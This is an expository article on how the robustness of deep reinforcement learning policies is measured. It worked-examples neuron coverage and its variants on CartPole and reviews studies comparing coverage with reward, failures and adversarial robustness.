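# Robustness Assessment Metrics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies

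## What robustness of a learned policy means and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that adjusts is a neural network. The trained network serves as a policy, a rule that picks an action, or gives a probability to each action, in every situation. Engineers have trained such policies to play video games, make simulated robots walk and steer simulated cars. A policy that does well in its training conditions may do badly if a sensor drifts or a joint has more friction than the simulator assumed. Robustness assessment metrics measure how much performance a policy loses, or could lose, under such changes.

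### A pole on a cart

The CartPole task is small enough to show all the basic concepts. A cart moves along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the policy has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library, describes the task on its documentation page *Cart Pole*. The state describes the situation at one moment and consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The policy has two actions, a push of fixed force to the left or to the right. Every step earns a reward of +1. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. It begins with each of the four numbers at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, and it ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

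The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so in CartPole it equals the number of steps the policy survives and cannot exceed 500. The average return under the unchanged conditions of training is the policy's nominal performance. Most training algorithms work with a discounted return, which gives later rewards less weight:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a perfect 500-step episode with an undiscounted return of 500 has a discounted return of about 99. A network that estimates discounted future reward will therefore output values on the scale of 99, not 500.

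### What training leaves behind

A deep Q-network (DQN) learns the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, which is the discounted return expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained the network by moving each estimate towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. Consecutive steps are too similar to be good training data, so the algorithm stores past steps in a memory and learns from random samples of them. The network has one output per action, so two in CartPole, and the policy takes the action with the largest output.

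Actor-critic methods adjust action probabilities directly. The actor gives each action a probability, and the critic estimates the state value $V(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy. After a few steps, the algorithm adds the rewards received to the critic's estimate of the return still to come, then subtracts the critic's estimate for the starting state. The chosen action becomes more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if it is negative. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, in which parallel workers update a shared network without waiting for one another. A2C is a synchronous version, in which the workers wait for one another.

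PPO is an actor-critic method that reuses each batch of experience for several updates, which can change the policy too much. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore tracked the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and used a technique called clipping to remove the incentive to move that ratio outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty.

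For each CartPole state, a trained DQN outputs two action values, while A2C, A3C and PPO output two action probabilities and one state value. This difference affects how robustness can be measured. In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) tested DQN, A2C and PPO2 (an implementation of PPO) on CartPole with a procedure that requires the worst action in each state. DQN's action values identify this action directly. For A2C and PPO2, they had to reconstruct action values from the critic as $Q(s_t,a) = r(s_t,a) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, which also requires knowing what state each action would lead to. The reconstructed values still differ slightly in meaning from DQN's, because DQN's values assume the best possible actions afterwards and a critic's values assume the current policy.

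When a policy outputs action probabilities, the tester must also choose whether to sample each action or always take the most probable one. With sampling, the policy's behavior will vary between episodes even without any perturbation.

### Three properties that share a name

Researchers use "robust" in at least three senses. Schulman and colleagues mean that training is "successful on a variety of problems without hyperparameter tuning". Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a person fixes before training starts. The 2013 DQN paper uses the word in the same sense when it calls its approach robust for handling seven Atari games with one set of settings.

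*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) measures an algorithm's sensitivity as the difference between its average score when tuned separately for each environment and its average score with the best single setting for all of them. In 4.3 million runs of PPO variants, the normalisation methods that raised tuned performance also raised sensitivity. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that most algorithms are sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters, though which ones often changes with the dataset. These results describe the training procedure, so they are useful to anyone about to train a policy, but they don't show whether a particular trained network copes with a noisy sensor.

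Generalisation is a separate property. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines zero-shot generalisation as performance on environment instances that were absent from training, with no further learning allowed. In Procgen, a suite of games with automatically generated levels, the usual protocol trains on 200 levels and tests on the full range. DQN combined robust training with poor generalisation. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the same network design and training procedure worked for every Atari game, but a network trained on one game could not play another well. Neither result shows how a trained network would perform if noise were added to the screen.

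That last question concerns the robustness of a finished policy, which is what "robustness" means from here on. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes the problem as one in which a policy learns in a single environment and then has to work in altered versions of it. The usual measure, used in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025), is how far performance falls below its level in the clean environment.

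Robustness is hard to separate clearly from generalisation. Kirk and colleagues count robust reinforcement learning as a sub-problem of generalisation, and a CartPole with a pole twice as long could be considered either a perturbed environment or a new one. In practice, a test counts as a robustness test when the tester specifies a nominal condition, limits the departure from it with a perturbation budget, and compares the results under the nominal and perturbed conditions.

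A robustness test also needs to separate the effect of a perturbation from the policy's ordinary variation. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran a fixed policy many times under unchanged conditions and recorded the spread of its returns and the average of its worst ones. These measure reliability rather than robustness, because nothing is perturbed, but they give a robustness test its baseline. For example, a loss of 20 steps under noise means little if the return already varies by 50 without noise.

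A robustness score is nearly useless without the nominal performance beside it, because a policy that performs badly can still get a perfect score. For example, a CartPole policy that always pushes left lets the pole fall almost at once, but errors in its observations cannot change its actions. Its retention ratio (performance under perturbation divided by nominal performance) is therefore 1. Kirk and colleagues point out the same problem with the generalisation gap, which is zero for a model that performs at chance in both training and testing.

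### Where a perturbation enters and how a tester chooses it

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) sorts the field along two axes, the target of the perturbation and the degree to which it is adversarial. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of robust training methods, draw finer distinctions along both. Four of their entry points are easy to picture in CartPole:

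- Observation: the policy receives a pole angle that is wrong by one degree, while the real pole stays where it is.
- Action: the policy commands a push to the left, and the cart gets a weaker push or one to the right.
- Dynamics: the pole is longer or the track has friction, so the same push in the same state leads somewhere else.
- Timing: the policy works from a reading two steps old, or its push arrives late.

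*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), an earlier benchmark, models the observation and action cases as functions inserted between policy and environment. An observation disruptor changes the true state $s_t$ to $\tilde{s}_t = D_s(s_t)$ before the policy receives it, and an action disruptor changes the action $a_t$ to $\tilde{a}_t = D_a(a_t)$ before the environment executes it. The 2024 survey points out that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the action the policy selects, whereas friction on the track affects the cart whatever action the policy selects.

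Some benchmarks also perturb the reward, including RobustRLlib and *OmniPiano* (2026), a set of piano-playing tasks for simulated hands. These perturbations are irrelevant to a finished policy, and the survey excludes them on the ground that the reward function matters only during training. Chen and colleagues also include changes of appearance and task layout, such as different lighting or a relocated goal. Changes of appearance don't affect a CartPole policy, which receives only four numbers as input, but they matter a great deal for a robot that works from camera images.

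The simplest way to choose a perturbation is at random, for instance by adding fresh noise to all four CartPole readings at every step. A fixed change, such as gravity 20 per cent stronger for the whole episode, is easier to repeat exactly. An adversary chooses the perturbation that hurts the particular policy most. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple example, an attack that replaces the true next state with whichever state within a small distance of it has the lowest estimated action value. Random noise estimates the average loss, while an adversary searches for the worst loss within the perturbation budget, and a policy can do well on one test and badly on the other.

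Behzadan and Hsu set the adversary's budget by limiting the number of features it may alter in an observation, the number of observations it may alter, or the probability of altering each one. A limit is necessary because enough pushes in the wrong direction will make any policy fail to balance the pole.

When a perturbation occurs in an episode matters as much as its size. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that perturbations in reinforcement learning compound along a trajectory, unlike in supervised learning, where a network labels each example separately and an error on one does not affect the next. In CartPole, a wrong push tilts the pole, so the next decision starts from a worse state. The same error may lose no reward at one moment and end the episode at another.

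Results from RobustRLlib suggest that a single robustness score would leave out most of what a user needs to know, so a policy should be called robust or fragile only with respect to a named perturbation. Chen and colleagues froze their policies after training and tested them all under the same set of perturbations. Among the methods that learn by interacting with an environment, one that trains under randomised physics performed best when the dynamics changed or actions were delayed, while one that trains against an observation-perturbing adversary performed best when observations or actions were corrupted. A separate robot policy that works from camera images and instructions kept 0.95 of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity but 0.33 under the heaviest image blur.

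### Four families of measure and three tests of validity

The best-known measure of a network's internal activity is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of inputs activates above a threshold. Measures of performance under perturbation compare the policy's return in altered conditions with its nominal return. Trained-adversary measures use a second program that learns to attack the policy, and they report the adversarial regret, which is the nominal return minus the return under attack. Formal proof establishes a bound that holds for every perturbation within the budget, including untested ones. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) describes a related method that computes guaranteed lower bounds on action values and uses them to choose safer actions, with CartPole among its test cases.

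The same survey describes existing robustness metrics as inadequate and treats them as steps toward better ones. How much a given metric can be trusted depends on its validity, which is how closely its score tracks the robustness it is meant to measure. Three tests help assess validity.

A robustness score should predict failures, so policies with worse scores should fail more often under perturbations that were not used to compute the score. A return-based measure already records one kind of failure, but whether it predicts other kinds is an open question. A measure based on internal activity has no such built-in link to failures like dropped poles, so researchers have to demonstrate one.

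One check on a robustness score is whether it ranks policies in the same order as other measures. Two measures may disagree and both be correct, as when policy A beats policy B under random noise but loses to it under attack. Disagreement is more serious when the measures use the same source of perturbation, the same way of choosing it and the same budget.

A robustness score may not mean the same thing for policies trained in different ways. In CartPole, a well-trained DQN outputs action values that can approach 99, while a PPO actor outputs probabilities between 0 and 1, so a metric based on output size compares different units. Attacks guided by action values have a less visible problem. If the critic's estimates are poor, the adversary will choose weak attacks, and the policy will look more robust than it is.

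## How neuron coverage is computed for a policy

Neuron coverage comes from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program their tests run. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes. If a faulty line runs only on one rare input value and no test contains that value, the program passes its tests despite the fault, but the coverage figure shows that a line went untested. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) reports that a European space-engineering standard requires 100 per cent statement coverage for software at two levels of criticality.

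Statement coverage is nearly useless for neural networks, because the same few lines of code run for every input and the learned behaviour is in the weights. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, and the inputs executed all of the code every time. They proposed counting activated neurons instead.

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A neuron that outputs 0 has no influence on the next layer, so Pei and colleagues treated it much like a program statement that did not run.

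### The basic formula

Let $N$ be the set of neurons, $T$ the set of test inputs, $out(n,x)$ the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ a threshold that the tester chooses. Neuron coverage is then

$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : out(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

*DeepXplore* counts a neuron as covered once a single input activates it, although its printed formula has "for all" where the one here has "for at least one". Under the "for all" version, adding tests could never raise coverage. *RobOT* (2021), a later paper on testing networks, also interprets the measure as "for at least one". *DeepXplore* illustrates the measure with a toy network of eight neurons that tells cars from faces. Given a picture of a red car, five of the neurons have outputs above 0, so coverage is 5/8, or 0.625.

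Coverage falls as the threshold rises, and there is no agreed value. Pei and colleagues used thresholds from 0 to 0.75, while *DeepTest* (2017), which tests steering networks for self-driving cars, used 0.2. Testers often rescale a layer's outputs to between 0 and 1 before applying the threshold:

$$\text{scaled output} = \frac{out - \min(out)}{\max(out) - \min(out)}$$

Scaling uses the minimum and maximum outputs among the neurons of one layer for one input. Ma and colleagues objected that a scaled output of 0.3 therefore means something different for each input. They also objected to using one threshold for every neuron, since a neuron whose outputs are always small never counts as active, however much those outputs vary. When they added adversarial images (images altered to make a classifier fail) to an ordinary test set, neuron coverage barely changed at any of four thresholds.

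### Refinements based on each neuron's range

Ma and colleagues replaced the shared threshold with a separate range for each neuron. They ran the training data through the trained network and recorded each neuron's lowest output, $low_n$, and highest output, $high_n$. For networks that recognize handwritten digits, they used the 60,000 training images in the standard MNIST dataset.

K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections and measures the share of sections that the test outputs reach:

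$$KMNC = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} \text{number of sections of } n \text{ reached}}{k \times |N|}$$

Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage concern outputs outside the range. If $U$ is the number of neurons that some test input pushes above $high_n$, and $L$ the number that some test input pushes below $low_n$, then

$$NBC = \frac{U + L}{2|N|}, \qquad SNAC = \frac{U}{|N|}$$

For example, suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data and the tester sets $k$ to 5. Four test inputs produce outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 11. The first three fall in two of the five sections, so k-multisection coverage is 0.4. The output of 11 lies above the range and no output lies below it, so boundary coverage is 0.5 and strong activation coverage is 1. If this is a ReLU neuron, its output cannot fall below 0, so its boundary coverage cannot exceed 0.5.

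Top-k coverage needs no recorded range. It counts a neuron as covered if, for at least one test input, the neuron is among the $k$ most active in its layer:

$$TKNC = \frac{|\bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_{l} top_k(x,l)|}{|N|}$$

where $top_k(x,l)$ is the set of the $k$ most active neurons in layer $l$ on input $x$.

*ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs many such measures through one interface. The tool follows the same division, profiling the training data for k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage but not for basic or top-k coverage. The user can choose what fraction of the training data to profile. A smaller fraction can narrow the ranges but not widen them, so scores based on different fractions aren't strictly comparable.

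The refined measures did increase when Ma and colleagues added adversarial images to 10,000 ordinary ones. On a digit classifier with 148 neurons, one attack raised k-multisection coverage from 39.7 to 52.3 per cent and strong activation coverage from 13.5 to 27.7 per cent. However, adding images cannot lower coverage, and the comparison has no control that adds 10,000 more ordinary images instead. Ma and colleagues caution that higher coverage does not necessarily reveal new defects.

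### Four versions for reinforcement learning

A policy receives its inputs one step at a time, over many episodes. Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020), in *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore defined coverage for a given moment in a run. Let $\lambda(n,i,e)$ be 1 if neuron $n$ is active at step $i$ of episode $e$, and 0 otherwise. Coverage at a single step is

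$$NC(i,e) = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} \lambda(n,i,e)$$

Cumulative coverage counts every neuron that has been active at least once so far:

$$CNC(i^*,e^*) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \lambda(n,i,e) = 1 \text{ at some step up to } (i^*,e^*)\}|}{|N|}$$

Each formula also has a version for a single layer, which replaces $N$ with the neurons of that layer:

| Version | Neurons counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
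| Per step | Active at this step | All neurons |
| Per layer | Active at this step, in one layer | Neurons in that layer |
| Cumulative | Active at least once so far | All neurons |
| Cumulative per layer | Active at least once so far, in one layer | Neurons in that layer |

Per-step coverage can rise and fall during an episode, but cumulative coverage never falls, so it depends on how long the tester runs the policy. K-multisection coverage works only cumulatively, because a single input puts each neuron's output in at most one section. *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on choosing which tests to run first, observes that almost all single tests therefore get the same k-multisection score.

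Trujillo and colleagues applied their four versions to two DQNs on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They found that higher coverage was not associated with higher reward. The paper does not state the threshold behind $\lambda$, so readers cannot reproduce the scores from its text alone. One of the two networks contains a layer that only copies the previous layer's outputs into a single list. If the total includes both layers, it counts the same outputs twice.

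### An example with eight neurons

Cumulative coverage can rank a failing policy above a competent one. For example, two CartPole policies could share a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of eight ReLU neurons and differ only in the weights from those neurons to the two actions. The coverage threshold in this example is 0.

The competent policy pushes the cart back under the pole, keeps the pole within 4 degrees of vertical and lasts all 500 steps. The failing policy has its two actions swapped, so it pushes the cart the wrong way. Its pole falls in about ten steps, to the left in some episodes and to the right in others.

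| Neuron | Active when | Competent policy | Failing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pole leans right | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The pole leans left | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | The pole is rotating to the right | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | The pole is rotating to the left | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | The cart is within its limits (every step) | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | The pole leans right by more than 6 degrees | No | Yes |
| 7 | The pole leans left by more than 6 degrees | No | Yes |
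| 8 | The pole is rotating right faster than 60 degrees per second | No | Yes |
| | **Cumulative coverage** | **5/8 = 0.625** | **8/8 = 1** |

After ten episodes each, the competent policy has taken 5,000 steps and the failing policy about 100, yet the failing policy has higher coverage. Per-step coverage has the same flaw, since it can also be higher for the failing policy. When the competent policy's pole leans slightly right and is rotating back to the left, three of the eight neurons (1, 4 and 5) are active, so coverage is 0.375. When the failing policy's pole has passed 6 degrees and is falling fast to the right, five neurons (1, 3, 5, 6 and 8) are active, so coverage is 0.625.

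### What changes when the network is a policy

A policy generates its own test inputs, because each action affects the next state. Its coverage therefore depends on the policy, the environment and the test set, including the starting states and the number of episodes. With image classifiers, a tester can fix the test set in advance and run the same 10,000 images through two classifiers, so any difference in coverage must come from the networks. In the CartPole example, the two policies have identical hidden neurons and would get identical scores on one fixed list of states, so the whole gap between 0.625 and 1 comes from the states they visited.

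A policy also has no fixed training set from which to take each neuron's range. Kusari (2020) points out in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the simulated environment generates the data during training. Because the weights keep changing, an output recorded early in training comes from a network quite different from the finished one. Parallel workers further complicate the record.

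A tester could instead record the ranges while running the finished policy for some extra episodes. But the competent CartPole policy would never activate neurons 6, 7 and 8, so their ranges would run from 0 to 0. These ranges couldn't be divided into sections, and any positive output would count as beyond the boundary. The same output could count as within the range if the ranges came from the failing policy.

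The score also depends on design choices that need not affect how the policy behaves:

- **Threshold.** In a ReLU network, an engineer can double a neuron's output and halve the weights that carry it to the next layer. The policy chooses exactly the same actions, but at a threshold above 0 its coverage may rise.
- **Activation function.** Some policies use tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. A neuron at −0.9 affects the next layer as strongly as one at 0.9, but with a threshold of 0 or more, only the neuron at 0.9 counts as active.
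- **Reward scale.** Every reward in CartPole is +1, so a trained DQN's two outputs are positive in almost every state and count as active at a threshold of 0. In a task that gives −1 per step, a good policy's outputs would mostly be negative and count as inactive.
- **Layer size.** Large layers dominate the total. Adding two output neurons that are always active to the CartPole network would raise the competent policy's coverage from 5/8 to 7/10.

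Even for image classifiers, the choice of coverage measure can change which network ranks higher. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through VGG-19, which has 16,168 neurons, and ResNet-50, which has 94,059. Top-k coverage with $k = 1$ was 58.8 per cent for VGG-19 and 26.8 per cent for ResNet-50. K-multisection coverage with 10,000 sections was higher for ResNet-50, at 22.8 per cent compared with 13.5 per cent for VGG-19.

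### The case for coverage

Proponents defend coverage mainly as a measure of how thorough a test set is. Pei and colleagues argue that randomly chosen inputs rarely activate unusual combinations of neurons, so errors that depend on those combinations stay hidden. They imagine a network with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to the colour red, which might mistake a clown's face for a car. Ordinary test sets contain few red noses. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, describes the assumption behind this work, that tests are more likely to expose errors when they explore more of a network's behaviour.

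Pei and colleagues offer some evidence that neuron activity reflects how a network treats its inputs. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, while images of two different digits shared 45.9. This supports the idea that different neurons take part in different decisions, but it doesn't show that activating an untested neuron is likely to reveal an error. Pei and colleagues say that high coverage alone may not reveal many errors. Their tool also searches for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree.

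Testers can also compute coverage on unlabelled inputs. Trujillo and colleagues consider this especially useful in reinforcement learning, where several actions may be acceptable in a given state and the best long-term choice is hard to establish. The advantage is limited because the environment already calculates a return without labels. But coverage can help identify situations that the test episodes left out, which the return doesn't show.

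In the CartPole example, the competent policy's three inactive neurons show that the pole never leaned more than 6 degrees during testing. A sudden shove could tilt it further, and the policy's ability to recover from that is untested. The tester can check by starting some episodes with the pole at 8 degrees. Used this way, a coverage of 0.625 is a reason to add tests and shouldn't be read as a grade for the policy.

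### Measuring the states directly

Testers can also look for untested situations by examining the states instead of the neurons. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites doubts from several studies about whether neuron coverage helps generate tests for systems that act step by step. Guo and colleagues describe an alternative, published by Shi, Yin and Zheng in 2024, that divides each state variable's range during training into equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. Similar measures cover actions and combinations of state variables.

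The number of combinations grows quickly as more variables are combined. With ten sections per variable, CartPole's four variables have 40 sections in total, the six pairs of variables have 600 combinations, and all four variables together have 10,000. A driving task that describes five vehicles with five numbers each would have $10^{25}$ combinations, far more than any test could visit.

Kusari's Approximate Pseudo-Coverage (APC) avoids this problem by compressing the states to two dimensions. The calculation has five steps:

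1. Run a set number of training episodes and store every state.
2. Reduce the stored states to points on a plane with t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring states close together.
3. Lay a grid over the points, with a cell size that the user chooses, and mark every cell that contains a point.
4. Clear the stored states, repeat the process for the next batch of episodes, and add the newly occupied cells to the count.
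5. Divide the number of occupied cells by the total number of cells.

Kusari calls the measure "pseudo" coverage because a higher value is better but there is no exact upper limit, unlike statement coverage, where 100 per cent means that every statement ran.

After Kusari trained a DQN on CartPole for 600 episodes, the plotted states still had gaps. A second version of the training chose starting states either to reach unexplored areas or to stay close to starting states that had scored well. Across 50 runs of each version, the second had 19.5 per cent higher APC and 42.3 per cent higher reward per episode than the first after 1,000 episodes. The wider coverage may not have caused the higher reward, because starting near states that had scored well could raise the reward by itself.

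APC doesn't depend on a neuron threshold, an activation function or the size of a layer, so a tester can compute it the same way for any training algorithm. Its weak point is t-SNE, which distorts distances and areas. t-SNE also produces a new layout for each batch, so the same grid cell can stand for different states in different batches. APC also measures the states visited during training, when a DQN still takes some random actions to explore, and the finished policy may visit far fewer. Applying state coverage to finished policies would not solve the ranking problem. The failing CartPole policy could again score higher, because its pole passes through every angle up to 12 degrees as it falls.

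## Studies that compare neuron coverage with reward, failures and robustness

The CartPole example shows that neuron coverage can rank a failing policy above a competent one. It doesn't show how often this happens with trained policies, and few researchers have studied that question. The main evidence on reinforcement learning comes from three studies of neuron coverage, published between 2020 and 2024, and from one search method that tracks states instead of neurons. There is much more work on image classifiers, most of it from 2019 to 2023.

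In these studies, some researchers used neuron coverage to score the trained network, while others used it to judge a test set, guide a search for failures, or choose training data. A bad result for one use doesn't show that coverage is unsuitable for the others.

### Coverage and return in Mountain Car

Trujillo and colleagues took two DQNs for Mountain Car from public code repositories and recorded which neurons were active at every step. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, and the policy can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the top, which gives a reward of 10. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so a policy that never reaches the top has a return of −200. Model A has four hidden layers and receives the current and previous states. Model B has two hidden layers and receives only the current state. Model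 A never learned to reach the top with its original reward, so the researchers used Model B's reward instead.

Each network was trained in five stages of 1,000 episodes. There were 20 test episodes for every training episode in which the car reached the top. Model A had 37,260 test episodes, which implies 1,863 successful training episodes out of 5,000. Model B had 74,240, which implies 3,712.

| | Model A | Model B |
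|---|---|---|
| Average cumulative coverage in training | 95% | 86% |
| Fall in average coverage from training to testing | 45% | 30% |
| Test episodes that reached the top | 42% | 77% |
| Pearson correlation of coverage with return | −0.06 | −0.56 |

Model A had higher neuron coverage in training than Model B but succeeded less often. In testing, Model B had the higher coverage, at 56 per cent against 50 if the reported falls of 30 and 45 per cent are in percentage points, or about 60 against 52 if they are relative. Model B also had twice as many test episodes in which to activate its neurons. With only two networks, neither comparison is strong evidence of how coverage relates to success.

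The correlations use more data because they compare episodes within training, and they use per-step rather than cumulative coverage. A Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Model A's coverage was almost unrelated to its return, while Model B tended to have lower returns when more of its neurons were active. A rank-based statistic gave nearly the same values. Trujillo and colleagues had the impression from the graphs that the last layer's coverage followed the return, but no layer in either network had a Pearson correlation above 0.02.

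They explain the negative sign by the DQN's exploration, which activates many neurons and wastes steps. The training schedule makes random actions an unlikely cause. The probability of a random action started at 1 and fell by 0.05 after each episode to a minimum of 0.01, so the random phase lasted about 20 episodes out of 1,000. If each decrease was instead 5 per cent of the current value, it lasted about 90. Model B failed in 1,288 training episodes, and if the random phase lasted 20 episodes, at least 1,188 of those failures came after it ended. Exploration in a looser sense could still matter, since a half-trained network's actions can lead all over the valley even when none of them are random.

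Episode length is another possible cause of the −0.56 correlation. A failed episode lasts the full 200 steps and has the lowest possible return, and a longer episode usually passes through more states. If coverage counts every neuron that was active at any point in an episode, long failures will combine high coverage with low return whatever the network has learned. In CartPole, where each extra step earns a point, the same effect would push the correlation upwards. Repeating the calculation with only the first 80 steps of every episode would show how much of the correlation comes from length.

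All of these results concern return under training conditions. The study did not perturb the observations, actions or physics, so it compared coverage with reward, not with robustness. It also covered only one task and one algorithm. The results are a reason not to treat coverage as a stand-in for nominal performance, but they leave open whether coverage could predict a retention ratio.

### Coverage as a robustness score for classifiers

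The closest study to that missing test is from image classification. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared 100 classifiers. They trained 25 on ordinary images, then retrained those with adversarial images from one of three attacks to make the other 75. On each of two datasets, they computed every classifier's coverage with the same test images.

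One of their robustness measures was the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an image has to change before its classification can change. Neuron coverage had a Kendall correlation of between −0.16 and −0.29 with this score. A Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, −0.29 means that coverage and the CLEVER score agreed on about 36 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the other robustness measure, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Of the refined coverage measures, only strong activation coverage had a positive correlation with the CLEVER score, and this correlation was weak and appeared on one dataset.

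The main weakness of this comparison is that the classifiers ranged from very small networks to one with 101 layers. Coverage depends on the number and size of layers, so differences in architecture could hide a relationship that exists among similar networks. Dong and colleagues also found that correlations in one family of networks often had the opposite sign to those in the others, especially correlations between attacks and gains in robustness.

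The Mountain Car data can't show whether coverage is related to retention under noise, because they come from two networks with different layers, tested without noise. A cleaner experiment would train a few dozen policy networks with identical layers, run them all on one fixed list of states, and compare their coverage with their retention ratios under noise.

### Coverage as a guide to failures

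Finding failures is closer to coverage's original purpose. *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, presented at a software-testing workshop in May 2024, tested this use on a policy that plays Super Mario Bros. The researchers first learned a simplified model of the game as a Markov decision process, which lists states, the actions available in them and the probability of each next state. They then used the model to select test cases in several ways, and compared the failures each test set found with the neurons it activated. Intelligent selection found more failures, but the tests it selected did not necessarily have high neuron coverage. A tester who kept only the high-coverage test sets could therefore have discarded some of the most useful ones. The result comes from one agent and one game, but it is the most direct evidence on whether coverage identifies good tests for a policy.

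Testers can also search for unfamiliar states without examining the policy's neurons. CureFuzz, the tool in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, measures novelty with two small networks of its own. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first network's output for each state the tests visit. The prediction error is larger for states unlike those already visited, so the average error over an episode measures how novel the episode is.

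CureFuzz randomly samples a pool of starting scenarios, then repeatedly picks one, alters it slightly and runs the policy from there. It favours scenarios that are novel, that gave a low return, or that end very differently after a tiny change. The experiments compared how many crashes CureFuzz and two existing methods, MDPFuzz and G-Model, found in 12 hours. A crash is a collision or, for a walking robot, a fall. MDPFuzz measures novelty by how densely earlier tests cover similar sequences of states, while G-Model uses only the state in which an episode ends. The table gives the average number of crashes found by each method and by CureFuzz without its novelty signal.

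| System under test | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty | MDPFuzz | G-Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, reinforcement learning | 295 | 46 | 120 | 158 |
| Simulated car, imitation of an expert | 181 | 53 | 86 | 113 |
| Two-legged robot, reinforcement learning | 658 | 367 | 126 | 281 |
| Three cooperating agents, reinforcement learning | 85 | 29 | 52 | 185 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, supervised learning | 268 | 46 | 183 | 138 |

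Removing the novelty signal reduced the number of crashes found in all five systems, so searching for unfamiliar states helped. But a method's coverage of the state space was a poor predictor of how many crashes it found. With the two-legged robot, G-Model covered 0.011 per cent of the possible ground conditions and MDPFuzz covered 0.065 per cent, yet G-Model found more than twice as many crashes. With the cooperating agents, CureFuzz covered the most states but found fewer than half as many crashes as G-Model, whose crashes were concentrated near the edges of the playing area.

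The experiment shows that a tester can find many failures without access to the network, so the same search works for policies trained by any algorithm. It can't show that state novelty guides the search better than neuron coverage does, because none of the methods used neuron coverage.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) directly tested coverage as a search objective for image networks. They modified two standard adversarial attacks by adding a term that rewards spreading activity evenly across a layer's neurons. They varied the term's weight to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for six classifiers and two networks that steer a car from camera images.

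Eight networks, two attacks and four coverage thresholds gave 64 correlations between neuron coverage and attack success. Only two were both strong and positive, and 33 were negative. The average success rate fell from 65 per cent without the term that rewards coverage to 35 per cent at the term's highest weight. Some loss was to be expected, because an optimiser usually gives up some of one goal when it is given a second. The fall therefore shows how much optimising for coverage reduces attack success, but it doesn't show that tests which happen to have high coverage are worse.

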